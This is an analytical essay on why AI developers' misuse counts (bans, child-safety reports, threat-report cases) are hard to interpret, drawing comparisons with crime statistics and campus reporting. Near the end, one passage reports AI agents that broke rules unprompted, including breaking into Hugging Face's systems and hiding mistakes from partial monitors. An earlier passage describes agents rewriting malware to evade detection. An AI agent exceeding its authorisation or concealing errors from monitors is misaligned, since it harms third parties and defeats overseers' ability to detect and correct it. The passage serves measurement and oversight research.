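Anthropic updates its figures twice a year on its Transparency Hub. It reported 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 in the next edition (Anthropic, 2025) and 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). In the July 2026 edition, the count rose to 11.4 million, nearly eight times the previous figure (Anthropic, 2026).

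| | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Sent to NCMEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1,100,000 | 36,000 | 1,500 | 421 pieces of content |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 613 pieces of content |
| July–December 2025 | 1,450,000 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 5,005 pieces of content |
| January–June 2026 | 11,400,000 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 15,079 reports |

In the first half of 2025, bans fell by 37 per cent while the amount of content sent to NCMEC rose by 46 per cent. A reader who saw only one of these figures could have concluded that misuse of Claude was falling or rising, depending on which one it was.

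The definition of a ban may have widened later that year. In the two 2025 editions, Anthropic says it may act when it learns that a user has violated its Usage Policy, which lists what people may not do with Claude. The two 2026 editions refer to violations of "our policies", which include the Usage Policy, the consumer and commercial terms of service, and the Supported Region Policy. Someone who signs up from a country where Anthropic does not offer Claude breaks the last of these, even if they only want help with homework. A ban can therefore enforce a policy without the user having done anything harmful.

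Anthropic may always have counted such bans and only corrected the description. Either way, the change in wording cannot explain the jump to 11.4 million, because it came one edition earlier. Bans roughly doubled in that edition, then rose almost eightfold in the next, when the wording stayed the same. A wave of automated sign-ups, a new detector, or a decision to enforce an old rule could each produce a jump of that size. Until Anthropic breaks the total down by reason, the figure is close to useless as a measure of harmful use.

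Appeals give limited information about precision. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026. If each of those bans was a mistake, at least 0.37 per cent of its bans were wrong. 10.6 per cent of appeals succeeded, and if the people who appealed were typical of everyone banned, about 1.2 million bans were wrong.

The people who appealed probably weren't typical. A paying customer who has lost months of work has more reason to appeal than somebody who runs thousands of throwaway accounts, so the true number of mistakes is probably below 1.2 million. But some people with a good case never appeal, and reviewers wrongly reject some who do, so 42,000 is probably too low. Overturned bans also include any account that Anthropic decided to give a second chance. The higher figure is 28 times the lower one, and the disclosures don't include the information needed to narrow the range.

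Anthropic granted between 2.9 and 4.2 per cent of appeals in the three earlier periods, and then the rate more than doubled. People appealed 3.5 per cent of bans, about the same share as before. Perhaps the new bans were less accurate, or reviewers became more lenient. Anthropic should say which, because a detector that wrongly flags many people would also help to explain the 11.4 million.

The child safety column also changes units. For three editions Anthropic gave the number of pieces of content it had sent to NCMEC, and in July 2026 it switched to the number of reports, so the 5,005 pieces of content and the 15,079 reports can't be compared directly. The amount of content rose threefold if each report held one piece, as at OpenAI in 2025, and more than tenfold if each held 3.4 pieces, as at OpenAI in early 2024.

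The earlier rise, from 613 pieces to 5,005, coincided with a change in method. In 2025 Anthropic described only hash matching. The January 2026 edition added "detection classifiers", which can also recognise new images. Later figures suggest that these classifiers explain only a small part of the eightfold rise. In the first half of 2026 the classifier for new material accounted for 2,018 reports, or 13 per cent, and hash matching for 12,614. Another 193 concerned grooming, trafficking and similar matters, which leaves 254 reports unexplained. If the classifier found the same share in late 2025, the other methods still found about 4,300 pieces of content, seven times as many as six months earlier. Anthropic may have checked more uploads or used a larger database of hashes, or users may have uploaded more known abuse images.

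The new breakdown is an improvement because, if Anthropic keeps publishing it, readers will be able to compare hash matches over time without the classifier's detections mixed in. That would remove one source of false trends. Others will remain, and the figures cover only Anthropic's "first-party services", the ones the company runs itself.

### A high count at xAI

Counts rise with effort, but a high count is not necessarily a sign of care. xAI's record is a useful test. Fernández (2026), the company's head of government affairs for the Americas, wrote to Senator Grassley on April 22 that xAI had submitted over 135,000 reports in 2025 and over 127,000 already in 2026. xAI therefore averaged about 370 reports a day in 2025 and 1,130 a day in 2026, compared with 700 a day at OpenAI and 83 at Anthropic in the first half of 2026.

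The letter was a reply to the Senate inquiry that followed NCMEC's complaints about eight companies, including xAI. In late 2025, according to Fernández, NCMEC told xAI that its reports lacked details that police needed. By January 10, xAI had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users with fuller information. It also rebuilt its tools so that every report in 2026 would contain this information, including names, email addresses and phone numbers where xAI has them. xAI added IP addresses and session data too, which investigators can use to estimate a user's location.

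These are basic things to leave out. As with Amazon's scan, the effort seems to have gone into detection rather than into what happened next, and a count reflects only detection.

A count can also be high because a product makes abuse easy and many people use it for that. Fernández does not separate images that users uploaded from requests to Grok or images that Grok produced. Without that breakdown, readers cannot tell whether the daily rate tripled because of better monitoring, which the letter describes, or because of more abuse.

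The resubmitted reports may also account for some of the increase. The letter does not state whether the totals include them. If xAI sent one new report in January for each of the 28,255 users and counted it, old cases made up 22 per cent of the 2026 total.

So the premise that negligent developers report little holds only for those that don't look for misuse. A developer that looks, but sends in poor reports or releases a product with weak safeguards, can report more than anybody else. Based on the xAI letter, the company deserves some credit because it evidently looks, and by its own account it fixed the missing details within weeks of hearing about them.

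### Cases chosen for a threat report

Developers also describe misuse in threat reports, which collect case studies by their investigators. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and weapons development. Anthropic says these are the most notable and novel cases it has found and "aren't typical misuse".

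One case is enough to show that a type of misuse is possible. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until it went undetected. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Defenders learn a great deal from this case, regardless of how many other groups do the same.

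Claims about trends are less reliable. Anthropic described a largely autonomous espionage campaign in November 2025, and it now writes that the same way of operating has spread to every class of actor it investigated. It may well have spread, but Anthropic's investigators chose whom to investigate, and after November they knew what such a campaign looked like, which may have made similar ones easier to find.

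Adding up cases across reports does not help much either. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes a message from a "pig butchering" network, a scam operation that wins victims' trust before asking them for money. OpenAI had already reported on the same network in 2025, so a total of the operations in its reports could count that network twice.

Selected cases can also make a total seem better supported than it is. When OpenAI announced its 200-odd police referrals, it said they were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo found that the announcement linked to two news stories. In one, police in Brazil had arrested a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. He spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. Even if OpenAI was right about both cases, they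 make up at most 1 per cent of the referrals.

Statistics drawn from selected cases are the easiest to misread because they look like survey results. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, June 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that 560 of them (67 per cent) had used Claude to develop malware.

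Shortened descriptions of the figure can make it seem to cover more accounts than it does. Guru and colleagues explain that the 832 accounts are a subset of those they investigated and banned, selected because they had enough detail to classify the techniques. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary, correctly calls them accounts "banned for malicious cyber activity", but its opening description does not mention the selection. A headline could easily drop the word "cyber" as well, which would wrongly imply that two-thirds of all the accounts Anthropic banned were used to write malware.

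Anthropic banned about 2.14 million accounts in 2025, roughly 2,600 for each one that Guru and colleagues examined. The evidence supports a count of 560 malware developers, plus an unknown number among the accounts with too little detail to classify. It does not support applying the study's 67 per cent share to all bans, which would give 1.4 million. That share is not a safe estimate for cyber-related bans alone either, since people who build malware over many sessions probably leave more detail behind than people banned after one bad question.

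Guru and colleagues also found that the share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed, but it could have produced the whole rise. If there were 100 riskier attackers and 200 less risky ones, and Anthropic caught a tenth of each group, it would catch 10 and 20, so a third of its sample would be riskier. If it then caught a quarter of the riskier group and still a tenth of the other, it would catch 25 and 20, and the riskier share would rise to 56 per cent even though the attackers were the same.

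Guru and colleagues can reply that the mix of techniques changed too, with attackers using Claude less to build tools and more for work inside networks they had already entered. Searches for user accounts on a victim's system became 8.9 per cent more frequent, while phishing became 8.6 per cent less frequent. This is evidence of a real change in behaviour, but better detection of intruders inside networks would shift the mix in the same direction. The two explanations will be harder to tell apart next year, because Anthropic has since updated its classifiers to look for the techniques that the study linked to high-risk accounts.

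### Models that run on other people's computers

All of these disclosures depend on the developer being able to see what users do. When someone uses ChatGPT or Claude, the prompt goes to a server that the developer controls or rents, where a classifier can scan it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download and run on their own computer. Those users' prompts never reach the developer, so it has no conversations to scan or accounts to ban.

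When people run a downloaded model themselves, the developer's coverage of that use is zero, whatever it spends on safety. This matters when reading Stability AI's very low count in the first half of 2025, because people can download its image generator and run it themselves. Many open-weight developers also run their own service, where they can monitor use. If 5 per cent of a model's use passed through such a service and misuse were evenly spread, a perfect classifier would catch at most 5 per cent of the misuse. The actual share would probably be lower, because people with something to hide have a good reason to prefer a copy that nobody monitors.

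Companies that host other developers' models can fill part of this gap. Newsroom America reports that fal, a host for image and video models, tested OpenAI's new classifier, and that its reviewers confirmed 72 per cent of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. But the resulting reports would appear under the host's name, not the developer's. A ranking of model developers by CyberTipline reports would miss them and favour the developers whose models are hardest to monitor.

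### An incident index for insurers

Insurers want to know whether AI is becoming safer per use, a measure similar to road deaths per mile driven. Trout and colleagues tried to estimate this by combining public data from 2023 to 2025. Their incident index averages four series: incidents in a public database that draws on news stories, lawsuits over generative AI, disclosures by OpenAI, and disclosures by Anthropic. The company series include bans, content moderation and reports to NCMEC. A second index measures usage through the number of users and messages, the amount of computation, and business spending. They divided each series by its 2023 value, where they had one, so the indices show growth rather than absolute levels.

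By 2025 the incident index had risen to 3.77 times its starting value and the usage index to 19.26 times. Incidents per unit of usage had therefore fallen by about 80 per cent, which Trout and colleagues take as a sign that the technology is becoming more reliable.

They acknowledge that the company data are weak, because firms that invest more in detection find more violations and because the disclosures mix harm that occurred with harm that a ban or takedown prevented. They call the direction of the second bias "favorable" because counting prevented harms inflates the incident index, so the true improvement must be larger than the measured one.

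That would follow if the index measured how much harm occurs. It measures growth since 2023, so a constant share of prevented cases cancels out, and only a change in that share or in the detection rate matters. Leaving false positives and reporting habits aside,

**growth in the count = growth in misuse × growth in the detection rate**

so the index overstates the growth in misuse only if developers became better at detection. At OpenAI and Anthropic they probably did between 2024 and 2025, given the extra reviewers at one and the new classifiers at the other. For those two companies in those years, the conclusion about the direction of the bias is reasonable. It is an empirical finding about a particular period, however, and could reverse if usage grew faster than a company's capacity to review it.

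The direction is less clear for the index as a whole. Trout and colleagues suspect that the public database misses a growing share of incidents as AI becomes routine and journalists lose interest, which would make AI look safer than it is. Nobody has measured either effect, so nobody knows which is larger.

Trout and colleagues tested how much their result depends on the choice of series by recalculating the ratio of incidents to usage with each series, and each pair of series, left out. The ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions. The exception left out news incidents and lawsuits and kept only the company disclosures. In that version, the incident index reached 145.8 times its starting value, which is a 7.6-fold rise in incidents per unit of usage when measured against the full usage index. Trout and colleagues attribute this partly to missing data from 2023, which is fair. For instance, Anthropic's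 reports to NCMEC start at zero in their data and at one in NCMEC's list, and neither is a sensible base for measuring growth. Still, the finding that AI is becoming safer rests on the news incidents and lawsuits, with no support from the companies' misuse counts.

Comparing only OpenAI's 2024 and 2025 figures avoids the missing year. Between those years, its moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so cases per message fell by about 12 per cent. Misuse per message fell by more than half if OpenAI's detection rate doubled in that time, but rose by about 75 per cent if the rate halved.

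In 2024 OpenAI withdrew a feature that made shared conversations discoverable and removed the existing links in bulk. Those removals made up over 80 per cent of the moderation actions it took on its own initiative that year. Trout and colleagues rightly excluded them from this comparison, but could do so only because OpenAI had listed them separately. Anthropic reports its bans as a single number, so readers cannot make a similar adjustment to the 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, which is more than five times its total for all of 2025.

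## Police records and victim surveys

Police forces have published crime figures for far longer than AI developers have published ban figures, and both have the same weakness. A burglary is counted only if someone notices it and tells the police, and an officer then records it as a crime. Criminologists long treated the missing crimes as errors that better record-keeping would remove. In the 1960s, some began to treat police counts as partly a record of police work, and governments later funded victim surveys to measure crime without relying on police records.

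### How police work enters a crime rate

In *A Note on the Uses of Official Statistics* (1963), the sociologists John Kitsuse and Aaron Cicourel separated the processes that lead people to break rules from the processes that produce a published rate. Legislators define an offence, and police officers decide whether an event fits the definition and whether to record it. Selke and Pepinsky (1982) explain that, on this view, crime rates indicate how organisations work rather than how much crime there is. Kitsuse and Cicourel were not much concerned that official figures were unreliable measures of crime, because they wanted to use the figures to study the officials who produced them.

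A count depends on the true incidence of misuse as well as on how hard the developer looks, so the argument goes too far if taken literally. It would make Anthropic's 11.4 million bans evidence only about Anthropic. Wheeler (1967), in *Criminal Statistics*, argued more moderately that offenders, citizens and police jointly produce a crime rate, and that researchers need data on all three to interpret it.

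Wheeler's examples resemble the arguments companies make in defence of their CyberTipline totals. One analyst had attributed Los Angeles's high rate of known offences to an unusually efficient police department rather than to unusually lawless residents. The political scientist James Q. Wilson had compared a loosely trained force in an eastern American city with a highly professional one on the West Coast. The professional officers were more likely to pick up young people for minor offences, and their arrest rate was much higher. But without an independent measure of delinquency in the two cities, the comparison cannot show how much of the gap the police caused. A British Home Office study found that places with more police per head also had more reported offences, but Wheeler points out that the cause could run either way, because places with more crime may hire more police.

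Wheeler wanted the FBI to collect data on police departments, officers and complainants as routinely as it collected data on crimes. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly ask AI developers to explain how they define and detect each harm. Such information would let readers compare organisations that look for offences in similar ways.

Criminologists call the offences missing from police records the dark figure. *On Exploring the "Dark Figure" of Crime* (Biderman and Reiss, 1967) describes two camps that disagreed about what it meant. "Realists" wanted data that captured as much of the real crime as possible. "Institutionalists" held that crime has a valid meaning only through society's organised response to it, so an event that no institution has treated as a crime is hard to count as one.

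Biderman and Reiss concluded that which hidden crimes a new method reveals matters more than how many. A method that uncovers a million extra thefts and no extra assaults makes the total more complete, but it overstates theft's share of crime. They applied this to surveys as well as police records, since a survey also has to classify people's accounts as offences.

### Offences that police count well

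For some offences the police figures are good. Gove, Geerken and Hughes (1985) asked whether the FBI's figures are a valid indicator of serious crime and gave "an affirmative answer with minor qualifications". They argued that citizens and police together filter out trivial incidents, so the figures are a reasonable measure of what both regard as serious.

Homicide is the clearest case of reliable police data, because a body is hard to overlook and the police investigate whether or not anyone complains. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), which publishes the crime figures for England and Wales, prefers police data for homicide, robbery and offences involving weapons. Police recorded 512 homicides in the year to June 2026, down from 519 the year before. Recorded knife offences fell by 6 per cent, and hospital admissions for assault with a sharp object fell by 8 per cent. Hospitals admit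 patients without consulting police records, so the agreement is good evidence that knife violence fell.

Even homicide figures depend partly on when officials recognise a death as a homicide, so they can jump because of deaths in earlier years. The count for England and Wales in 2003 includes 173 victims of Harold Shipman, a doctor who had killed patients over more than two decades. The 2016 figures include 96 people who died in the Hillsborough stadium disaster of 1989.

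For crimes less serious than homicide, the reliability of police figures depends on the offence. *When Choice of Data Matters* compared FBI figures with the American victim survey from 1973 to 2012. The long-term trends were similar for robbery, burglary and car theft, but not for rape or aggravated assault. The survey's trend in serious violence also followed the homicide figures more closely than the police trend did, which suggests that the survey was the better guide to violence other than robbery. Whether an assault is reported and recorded depends more on the judgement of the victim and the officer than it does for car theft, where an insured owner usually needs a police report and there is little doubt about whether the car is missing.

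### Asking the victims

The first American victim surveys supplied evidence to a presidential crime commission in the 1960s. Researchers asked random samples of the public, nationally and in three cities, whether they had been victims of crime. *Surveys of Population Samples for Estimating Crime Incidence* (Biderman, 1967) attributes the main difficulties to victimization being infrequent and often not memorable. So a survey needs a very large sample and questions that help people remember.

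The US National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS) dates from the early 1970s. Its interviewers ask people aged 12 or older about crimes against them and their households, including crimes they did not report to the police. In 2025 they interviewed 152,150 people (Truman and Tapp, 2026, *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*). Interviewers for the Crime Survey for England and Wales, which began in 1981, ask people aged 16 or older face to face about crimes they experienced in the previous 12 months. Neither survey relies on police records, so changes in how police record crime do not affect the results.

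Many people decline to take part in victim surveys. In the American survey, 53 per cent of eligible households completed interviews in 2025, and 78 per cent of eligible people within those households did, so the survey reached roughly 41 per cent of the people it sought. The response rate in England and Wales was 48 per cent in the year to March 2026, far below its historical level, although ONS found little effect on the reliability of its estimates. The American survey also lost its October and November 2025 interviews when federal funding lapsed, so statisticians gave more weight to the remaining months of that half-year.

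The surveys leave out some crimes by design. They omit murder because its victims cannot be interviewed. The British survey excludes crimes against businesses and public bodies, tourists, and people living in care homes, student halls or prisons. It also excludes offences without a specific victim, such as drug possession. Victims of domestic abuse may not disclose it to an interviewer, so the British survey also asks about it in a section that people complete privately.

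Victim surveys can measure the share of crimes that victims report to the police, which police files cannot. Americans experienced 23.3 violent crimes per 1,000 people in 2024 and reported 11.2 of them, or 48 per cent, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics (2025). The share varies by offence. The bureau's *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS* put it at 73 per cent for robbery, 69 per cent for aggravated assault, 40 per cent for simple assault and 24 per cent for rape and sexual assault. At those rates, if robberies and sexual assaults were equally common, police would hear of about three times as many robberies.

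For England and Wales, ONS publishes the survey estimates beside the recorded offences. These are the figures for the year to June 2026, with the change from the previous year:

| | Survey estimate | Change | Recorded offences | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence with or without injury | 939,000 | not significant | 1,343,000 | about +1% |
| Criminal damage | 656,000 | not significant | 435,000 | none |
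| Fraud | 4.5 million | +11% | 349,000 | +15% |
| Computer misuse | 817,000 | +23% | 62,000 | +9% |

The last two rows use reports made directly to Report Fraud, the national reporting service. The survey found about 13 frauds for every one reported directly. UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, also sends reports to the service. These rose by 79 per cent to about a million, which ONS attributes mainly to more engagement with UK Finance's members. Judged by these reports alone, fraud would appear to have risen about seven times as much as the survey found.

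In the first row, the police recorded more violence than the survey estimated. Police figures include children under 16 and people outside private households, and the interviews miss some domestic violence. The survey therefore has a dark figure too, and subtracting the police count from the survey estimate does not show how much crime is hidden.

The wording of the questions matters too. American statisticians ran an old and a redesigned questionnaire in 2024. The old one produced the rate of 23.3 violent crimes per 1,000 people, and Truman and Tapp give 28.7 for the new one, which is 23 per cent higher. Sampling error may explain some of the gap. But a reader who compared the old figure for 2024 with the new one for 2025, which is 25.7, would find a 10 per cent rise in violence, even though the rate on the new questionnaire fell between those years.

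Police records and victim surveys often agree. Asher (2026), in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out*, notes that the American survey has generally, though not always, followed the FBI's figures. In 2025, violent crime fell by 9.3 per cent in the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026), and the survey's nearest equivalent, violence excluding simple assault, fell by 25 per cent. The survey's margin of error is wide. If the two years' samples were independent, the standard errors that Truman and Tapp publish would imply a fall of between about 3 and 47 per cent, a range that includes the FBI's figure.

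### When the two series moved apart

In the year to June 2017, police in England and Wales recorded 5.2 million offences, 13 per cent more than the year before, while the crime survey suggested that crime was falling. Recorded violence rose by 19 per cent. Ashmore reported in *Police recorded crime rises 13%* that the Office for National Statistics attributed some of the increase to better recording, although one of its statisticians thought that part of it was real.

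An inspection three years earlier had shown that the police could record many more of the crimes reported to them. *Crime-recording: making the victim count* (2014), by Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects police forces, covered all 43 forces in England and Wales. Inspectors checked a sample of more than 10,000 reports of crime to see whether the police had recorded each one as the rules required. They estimated that forces had failed to record 19 per cent of reported crimes, or more than 800,000 a year. The share was 33 per cent for violence and 26 per cent for sexual offences.

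This loss occurs after a victim reports to the police, so it compounds the earlier loss from victims who never report. If half of all victims report a crime and the police record two-thirds of those reports, the published count includes a third of the crimes. A victim survey measures the first loss, and an inspection of police files measures the second. For AI developers, the first loss corresponds to missed detections and the second to flags a company doesn't report, where r is the share it does report.

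The statistics regulator removed the accreditation of police recorded crime in January 2014, after finding that the underlying data might be unreliable. The figures were still unaccredited in October 2026, when ONS described them as "better indicators of police activity than crime trends". The survey remains accredited. It shows an estimated 36 per cent fall in violence in the decade to June 2026. Police recorded violence rose greatly from 2015, and ONS attributes the increase mainly to better recording.

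Better recording probably does not explain the whole rise in recorded crime, however. According to LBC, the total went from 4.2 million offences in 2014/15 to 6.6 million in the year to June 2025, an increase of 57 per cent, and ONS said improvements in recording standards had largely influenced it. If forces had been missing 19 per cent of reported crimes and then recorded every one, the count would have risen by

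**1 / 0.81 − 1 = 0.23, or 23 per cent.**

That is about two-fifths of the increase. Victims may have become more willing to report crimes, new offences and changes to the counting rules added cases, and some crimes became more common. The survey's estimate of fraud, for example, has risen by 34 per cent since 2017. The inspection puts an upper limit on how much of the rise better recording of reported crimes could have caused. Readers cannot work out a similar limit from any AI developer's disclosures.

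Recording rules can still reverse a trend within a single year. In April 2025 the Home Office clarified that a thief who threatens a shop worker has committed robbery of business property. Recorded robbery of business property then rose by 67 per cent in the year to June 2026. Robbery of personal property, which the clarification did not affect, fell by 7 per cent, but total recorded robbery rose by 10 per cent.

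### Whether more police means more recorded crime

If police effort adds to the count, hiring officers should increase recorded crime even if actual crime stays the same. The economist Steven Levitt tested this in *The Relationship between Crime Reporting and Police* (1998), using three separate data sets because each had weaknesses. All three gave similar results. Each additional officer was associated with roughly five more recorded serious crimes a year that would previously have gone unreported. Levitt considered this effect real but relatively small.

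A small effect can still badly distort an evaluation of the police. Suppose a city hires 100 officers, who prevent 800 crimes that would otherwise have been recorded. At Levitt's rate, their presence also leads to 500 additional reports. Recorded crime falls by only 300, so an analyst who relies on it concludes that the officers prevented less than half as many crimes as they did.

In one case, the distortion seems to have completely hidden the effect of extra police on violence. Studies had often found that more police reduced property crime but not violent crime. In *Why the Police Have an Effect on Violent Crime After All* (2012), Ben Vollaard and Joseph Hamed compared police force areas in England and Wales using both police records and the victim survey. Extra officers again appeared to do little about violence when it was measured with police records, but they reduced both violence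 and property crime in the survey. Vollaard and Hamed argue that larger forces record more of the violence that happens, which offsets the fall in violence itself.

An AI developer's safety team could be in the same position. If it doubled its detection rate and deterred half the people who misuse its model, its published count would stay the same, and outsiders would not see that misuse had halved.

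Levitt's estimate probably understates how strongly effort affects AI counts. Most police records begin when someone calls the police, so even a force that makes little effort hears about many burglaries, but a developer finds almost all the misuse it counts through its own searches. Drug possession is a closer comparison, because nobody calls to complain about it and the number of recorded offences depends mostly on how many people the police stop.

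### Which AI misuse has victims to ask

Criminologists addressed the problem by adding victim surveys rather than by perfecting police records. The surveys' errors do not depend on police effort, and this independence has been more useful than their accuracy, since more than half of the people selected do not answer. For AI misuse, a comparable source is available only where someone was harmed and knows it.

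Fraud is the most promising case, because victims usually discover that their money has gone and national surveys already cover it. But victims can't reliably tell whether a chatbot wrote the messages or software cloned the voice on the phone, and they have no way of knowing whose model it was. A survey could therefore measure fraud well, but it would measure AI-assisted fraud badly and couldn't measure fraud using a particular developer's model. It would still help in interpreting developers' ban counts. If developers banned three times as many scammers in a year when surveyed fraud was flat, a tripling of fraud is unlikely to explain the increase. Either developers were catching a larger share of scammers or scammers were switching to AI from older methods.

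Sexual deepfakes, realistic fake sexual images of real people, also have identifiable victims. The British survey's definition of sexual victimisation already includes the sharing of intimate images, and people answer those questions in private. But some victims never learn that an image exists, and the survey's estimates of sexual victimisation cover only people aged 16 or older. The American survey, which includes people from age 12, would reach more of the schoolchildren whose classmates make such images.

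Hacking often harms organisations, which household surveys leave out. Britain has a separate Cyber Security Breaches Survey for them. In the 2025 to 2026 edition, 19 per cent of businesses and 14 per cent of charities had been victims of at least one cybercrime in the past year. The survey has the same limitation as fraud surveys, since an IT manager who finds malware on a server may not know that an AI model wrote it.

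Victim surveys cannot count a request that ChatGPT refused, or research into a weapon that was never built, because neither has a victim to survey. These acts leave traces mainly in the developer's own logs. One alternative is to ask people anonymously about their own offences, as criminologists do for delinquency, but a person researching a weapon has little reason to answer honestly.

Victim surveys cannot reliably measure rare harms, even when victims know what happened. If a form of misuse harmed one person in 100,000 each year, a sample the size of the American survey would include one or two victims, and chance alone could double the estimate or reduce it to zero. For robbery, ONS prefers police records to its own survey because the survey finds so few victims that its estimates jump from year to year.

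### The dark figure of AI incidents

In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) apply the dark figure to the conduct of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. They excluded misuse directed by people and studied 18 incidents, made public between February and September 2026, in which agents broke rules without being told to. In the largest incident, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lemieux and Abouzeid warn that their collection contains only incidents that someone noticed and disclosed, so it cannot show how often agents behave this way.

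They then list cases in which the first look missed something. OpenAI's monitors covered 20 per cent of the samples in the training runs behind two of its reported cases. Anthropic's first search of its records found three of the four incidents in which Claude models reached real systems during security exercises. Hugging Face's first automated scan found a quarter of the stolen secrets that a later method recovered. Transluce, an independent research group, searched public records from a website-scanning service and moved the earliest known agent activity from May 2026 to March, and possibly to the previous November.

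Low coverage is a much bigger problem for counting a behaviour than for finding out that it exists. If an agent hides its mistakes in ten samples and a perfect monitor reads a random fifth of all samples, the monitor has about an 11 per cent chance (0.8 to the power of 10) of missing all ten. With 20 such samples, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. But the monitor would find only about a fifth of the cases, and it would have an 80 per cent chance of missing an act that happened only once. Anthropic's missed incident is a problem of sensitivity. The first search's sensitivity was at most three out of four, since the second search may also have missed something.

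Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that the company operating an agent usually also controls the record of what the agent did, and decides how to label it and when to publish it. They single out two sources outside that control, Transluce's search and a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute's test found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. That 8 per cent rate does not apply to ordinary use, because the institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. Most disclosures do not give the total number of runs, and Lemieux and Abouzeid want reporting systems to count the cases that safeguards contained as well as the failures.

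The comparison with crime is weaker when victims don't know they were affected. Many of the unrecorded crimes that victim surveys uncovered were ones the victims knew about but had not reported, whereas an organisation may not notice that an agent has probed its website. OpenAI has been notifying "dozens of third parties" that its agents affected, while a review of its logs continues. Before OpenAI contacted them, a victim survey would have missed any that had not noticed.

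## Campus crime reports and the meaning of zero

American colleges, like AI developers, have to publish a count that could damage their reputation. Since 1990 the Clery Act has required every college that receives federal aid to disclose crimes on or near its campus. The act is named after Jeanne Clery, a 19-year-old who was raped and murdered at Lehigh University in 1986. The crimes it covers include sexual assault, aggravated assault, robbery, burglary, domestic violence, dating violence and stalking. Each October, colleges send the previous three years' figures to the US Department of Education and make them available to students.

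A college counts a crime when somebody reports it and staff decide that the act covers its category and location. No conviction is necessary. The count omits an assault if the student tells only a friend about it, or if it happened in a flat across town. In 2015 the maximum fine for misreporting was $35,000 per violation, and a bill then before Congress would have raised it to $150,000.

### Nine campuses in ten at zero

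The American Association of University Women (AAUW), a non-profit that campaigns for women in education, found that 91 per cent of some 11,000 campuses reported no rapes in 2014 (Women in Academia Report, *AAUW Analysis Finds College Women May Not Be Comfortable Reporting Rapes*, 2015). The share for 2015 was 89 per cent (Women in Academia Report, *In 2015, 89 Percent of All Colleges and Universities Reported Zero Incidents*, 2017). AAUW wrote, "Schools that report zero rapes have work to do" (quoted in Mic, *Almost 90% of schools reported 0 instances of rape in 2015*).

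The 91 per cent is less damning than it sounds, because most of those campuses are tiny. AAUW looked separately at the 4,000 main campuses with at least 250 students and found that 76 per cent reported no rapes. Of the roughly 990 campuses of any size that reported at least one rape, about 960 were therefore these larger main campuses. Nearly all of the other 7,000, which are branch sites and very small colleges, reported zero, and for many of them an honest count would probably be zero.

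Some of the zeros were also missing data, so they contained no information about crime. An AAUW spokesperson confirmed to The Durango Herald that the analysis treated colleges that had missed the filing deadline as zeros.

That still leaves about 3,000 main campuses with no reported rapes in a year. Colleges often doubt their own figures. In *A case series measuring campus and clinic level factors*, researchers asked staff at campuses that were joining a sexual violence prevention programme to look up their latest Clery report. Only 8 of 27 thought it accurately represented how common sexual violence was on their campus.

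### What students say in surveys

Student surveys don't rely on a college's records, just as victim surveys don't rely on police records. *Campus Climate Survey Validation Study Final Technical Report* (Krebs, Lindquist and colleagues, 2016) describes one developed for the US Justice Department and tested at nine colleges. The online questionnaire asked about specific acts, rather than whether the student had been a victim of "sexual assault", and followed up on up to three incidents. It focused on the current academic year, which students remember better. About 23,000 undergraduates took part, including 54 per cent of the women invited.

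On average, 10.3 per cent of undergraduate women said they had experienced sexual assault that year, and 4.1 per cent said they had experienced rape. The figure for sexual assault ranged from 4.2 to 20.0 per cent across colleges. Campuses therefore seem to differ in how dangerous they are, and a low Clery count could partly reflect fewer assaults.

Clery rates are far lower than survey rates. The National Association of Scholars' *Measuring Sexual Assault on Campus* cites an annual rate of 0.0288 per cent in the 2013 Clery data, or about 3 assaults per 10,000 students. Even if every victim was a woman and women made up half of all students, the rate for women would be about 0.06 per cent. The survey average is nearly 180 times as high.

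Much of this gap comes from what the two sources measure. The survey counts students who were victims, wherever the assault took place, and includes unwanted touching. The Clery figures count only reported incidents in particular places, and most victims don't report. According to *Need for Sexual, Reproductive, and Mental Health Promotion Among Diverse College Students*, only 20 per cent of student victims go to the police, compared with 32 per cent of victims of the same age who aren't students. A 20 per cent reporting rate would by itself account for a factor of five. The gap therefore can't show how many reports colleges mishandle.

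Sceptics draw the opposite conclusion from the gap. *Institutionalized Discontent* points out that the University of California, Berkeley, with more than 18,000 women enrolled, received an average of 48 complaints of sexual harassment or violence a year between 2009 and 2013, and argues that the high survey rates bear no resemblance to this figure. But the figure counts only complaints, and the dispute is about whether victims complain.

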